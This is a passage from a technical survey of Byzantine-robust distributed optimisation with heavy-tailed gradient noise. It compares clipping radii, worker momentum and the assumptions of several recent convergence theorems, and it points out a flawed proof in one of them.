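The gap in speed occurs only for non-convex losses. Fatkhullin and colleagues proved that plain SGD is already optimal for convex and strongly convex losses, apart from differences in how convergence is measured. In the strongly convex case, SGD achieves this without using the value of p.

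### Tails and attackers want different radii

Centred clipping uses the same operation to defend against attackers, and its error has the same three parts as under bounded variance. Let σ now be the constant in the p-th moment condition, and suppose the reference point is the true gradient. With clipping radius τ, the clipping bias is at most about σᵖ/τ^(p−1), the variance of the honest average is at most about σᵖτ^(2−p)/n, and the attackers shift the average by about δτ.

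Without attackers, only the bias and the variance matter. Small steps suppress the effect of the variance, so the best radius is about σ(n/(Lγ))^(1/p), which grows without limit as the step size γ shrinks. With attackers, the server has to balance the bias against their pull, and the best radius is σδ^(−1/p) for any step size.

The best radius can be much smaller when some workers are attackers. With 25 workers, p = 1.5, L = 1 and γ = 0.0001, the best radius without attackers is about 4,000σ. If five of the workers are attackers, this radius lets them pull the average by about 800σ in every round. The best radius against them is 2.9σ.

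At this smaller radius, the squared error is of order δ^(2(p−1)/p)σ², which is δσ² when p = 2. With 20% attackers, this is 0.20σ² for p = 2, 0.34σ² for p = 1.5, and 0.58σ² for p = 1.2. No rule that uses a single round can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The earlier argument about rare reports still applies if honest workers occasionally report σ(2/δ)^(1/p).

Worker momentum resolves the conflict by separating the two tasks. Each honest worker clips its gradients at a large radius λ before averaging them, and the server's robust rule handles the attackers. If the newest gradient has weight w, the best radius is of order Aw^(−1/p), and the honest averages differ by about Aw^((p−1)/p) when the workers' data are alike. For p = 1.5 and w = 0.01, workers clip at about 21A and their averages differ by about 0.2A. A smaller w gives a longer memory, which enlarges the radius and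 brings the averages closer together. The larger radius doesn't help attackers, because the server's rule depends only on how far apart the honest averages are.

Choosing a radius is still difficult in practice. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024), which studies workers that communicate without a server, calls the radius "a very sensitive parameter". It also criticises an earlier method whose theoretical radius depends on knowing which workers are honest.

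### A Byzantine theorem with infinite variance

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning at Edge* (2023) had already combined attackers with heavy-tailed data, but its optimal error rates are for strongly convex losses. Tao and colleagues proved a non-convex theorem that allows infinite variance. Workers clip their gradients and apply momentum, and the server combines the results with a κ-robust rule and normalises the step. With high probability, the average gradient norm is at most of order

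[(1 + √κ)^(1/(p−1)) (1/n + √κ)/T]^((p−1)/(3p−2)) + √κ·G,

up to logarithms and constants of the problem. Here G² again bounds the mean squared difference between the honest workers' true gradients. (The paper states this bound as H, but its proofs use H².) If the workers' data are alike, the floor disappears.

Under this bound, training with 25 workers, five attackers and the smallest possible κ takes about 24 times as many rounds as training without attackers for p = 2, and about 38 times as many for p = 1.5. Part of the increase comes from the term √κ, which replaces the κ of earlier results. This term appears because the guarantee must hold with high probability in every round. Tao and colleagues also give a version of the bound for the average over many runs, which depends on 1/n + δ instead.

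The theorem drops the variance bound but assumes E‖g‖ᵖ ≤ Aᵖ for the whole stochastic gradient, not just its noise, so the norm of the true gradient can never exceed A. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) note in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* that assuming bounded gradients rules out even simple quadratic losses.

Tao and colleagues also state a theorem with the same rate for workers that clip their momentum instead of their gradients, but its proof is wrong. It relies on a lemma that E‖m‖ᵖ ≤ w^(p−1)Aᵖ in every round, where m is a worker's momentum. The lemma fails when every stochastic gradient is the same vector of length A, because the momentum approaches that vector and E‖m‖ᵖ approaches Aᵖ. With p = 1.5 and w = 0.01, the lemma's upper bound is only 0.1Aᵖ.

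In their experiments, two of ten workers were attackers and the honest workers' data differed greatly. All methods used nearest-neighbour mixing. On CIFAR-10, gradient clipping raised Krum's accuracy under the mean-shift attack from 43.9% to 47.9%, and the trimmed mean's accuracy under the sign-flipping attack from 17.6% to 24.6%. The baseline, the earlier method of Allouah and colleagues, neither clips gradients nor normalises its steps, so some of the gain may come from normalisation. Clipping the momentum worked about as well in most runs, despite the faulty proof.

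### What other theorems from 2026 assume

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* relaxes the condition on the loss instead. A function is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁ sup ‖∇f(u)‖)‖x − y‖,

where the supremum runs over the points u between x and y. The gradient may therefore change faster where it is longer. The function x⁴ satisfies this with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1, but it is not L-smooth for any L.

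On such a loss, attackers can make training diverge by moving the model far enough once. For example, with γ = 0.01, gradient descent on x⁴ converges from any point closer to zero than about 7.1. If attackers move the model to 10, the next honest step takes it to −30, and after that it diverges. Normalising prevents this because every step has length γ.

The theorem assumes that the variance of the gradient noise is at most σ², which can fail for losses like x⁴. If an example's loss is 0 or 2x⁴ with equal probability, its gradient has variance 16x⁶, which no constant σ² bounds for all x. The paper remarks that one could instead bound the p-th moment of the noise, but does not prove the result under that assumption. The change looks feasible because the paper measures the aggregation rule by unsquared distances, whose expectations can be finite even when the variance is infinite, whereas the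 usual definition of κ uses squared distances. The result would cover infinite variance without bounding the gradient, which no published non-convex theorem with attackers appears to do yet.

Islamov and colleagues clip for a third reason, to protect the workers' data. Under differential privacy, each worker clips what it sends and adds random noise in proportion to the radius, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular example was in its data. This favours a small radius, and the added noise makes attackers harder to detect. The "weaker assumptions" in the paper's title are weaker than bounded gradients, but the theorem still requires sub-Gaussian noise, which is a stronger assumption than bounded variance. They also point out that the rate of an earlier private method contradicts a known lower bound. The analysis of that method assumed that the workers' momentum vectors are independent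 and identically distributed.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* allows workers' data to have different distributions, but still assumes unbiasedness, bounded variance and independence between honest workers. It measures smoothness in a norm suited to matrices. Converting the noise bound to the matching norm for gradients can multiply σ by the square root of the matrix's smaller dimension, which is about 32 for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

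| Theorem | Condition on honest noise | Smoothness | Requires bounded gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Finite p-th moment, 1 < p ≤ 2 | L-smooth | Yes |
| *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* | Bounded variance | (L₀, L₁)-smooth | No |
| Islamov and colleagues | Sub-Gaussian | L-smooth | No |
| *Byzantine-Robust Muon* | Bounded variance | L-smooth in any chosen norm | No |

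None of these theorems covers linear regression with random features, where the variance grows without limit as the model moves away from the optimum. Byz-VR-MARINA does cover linear regression on a finite data set, because it needs no bound on the variance of the gradient itself.
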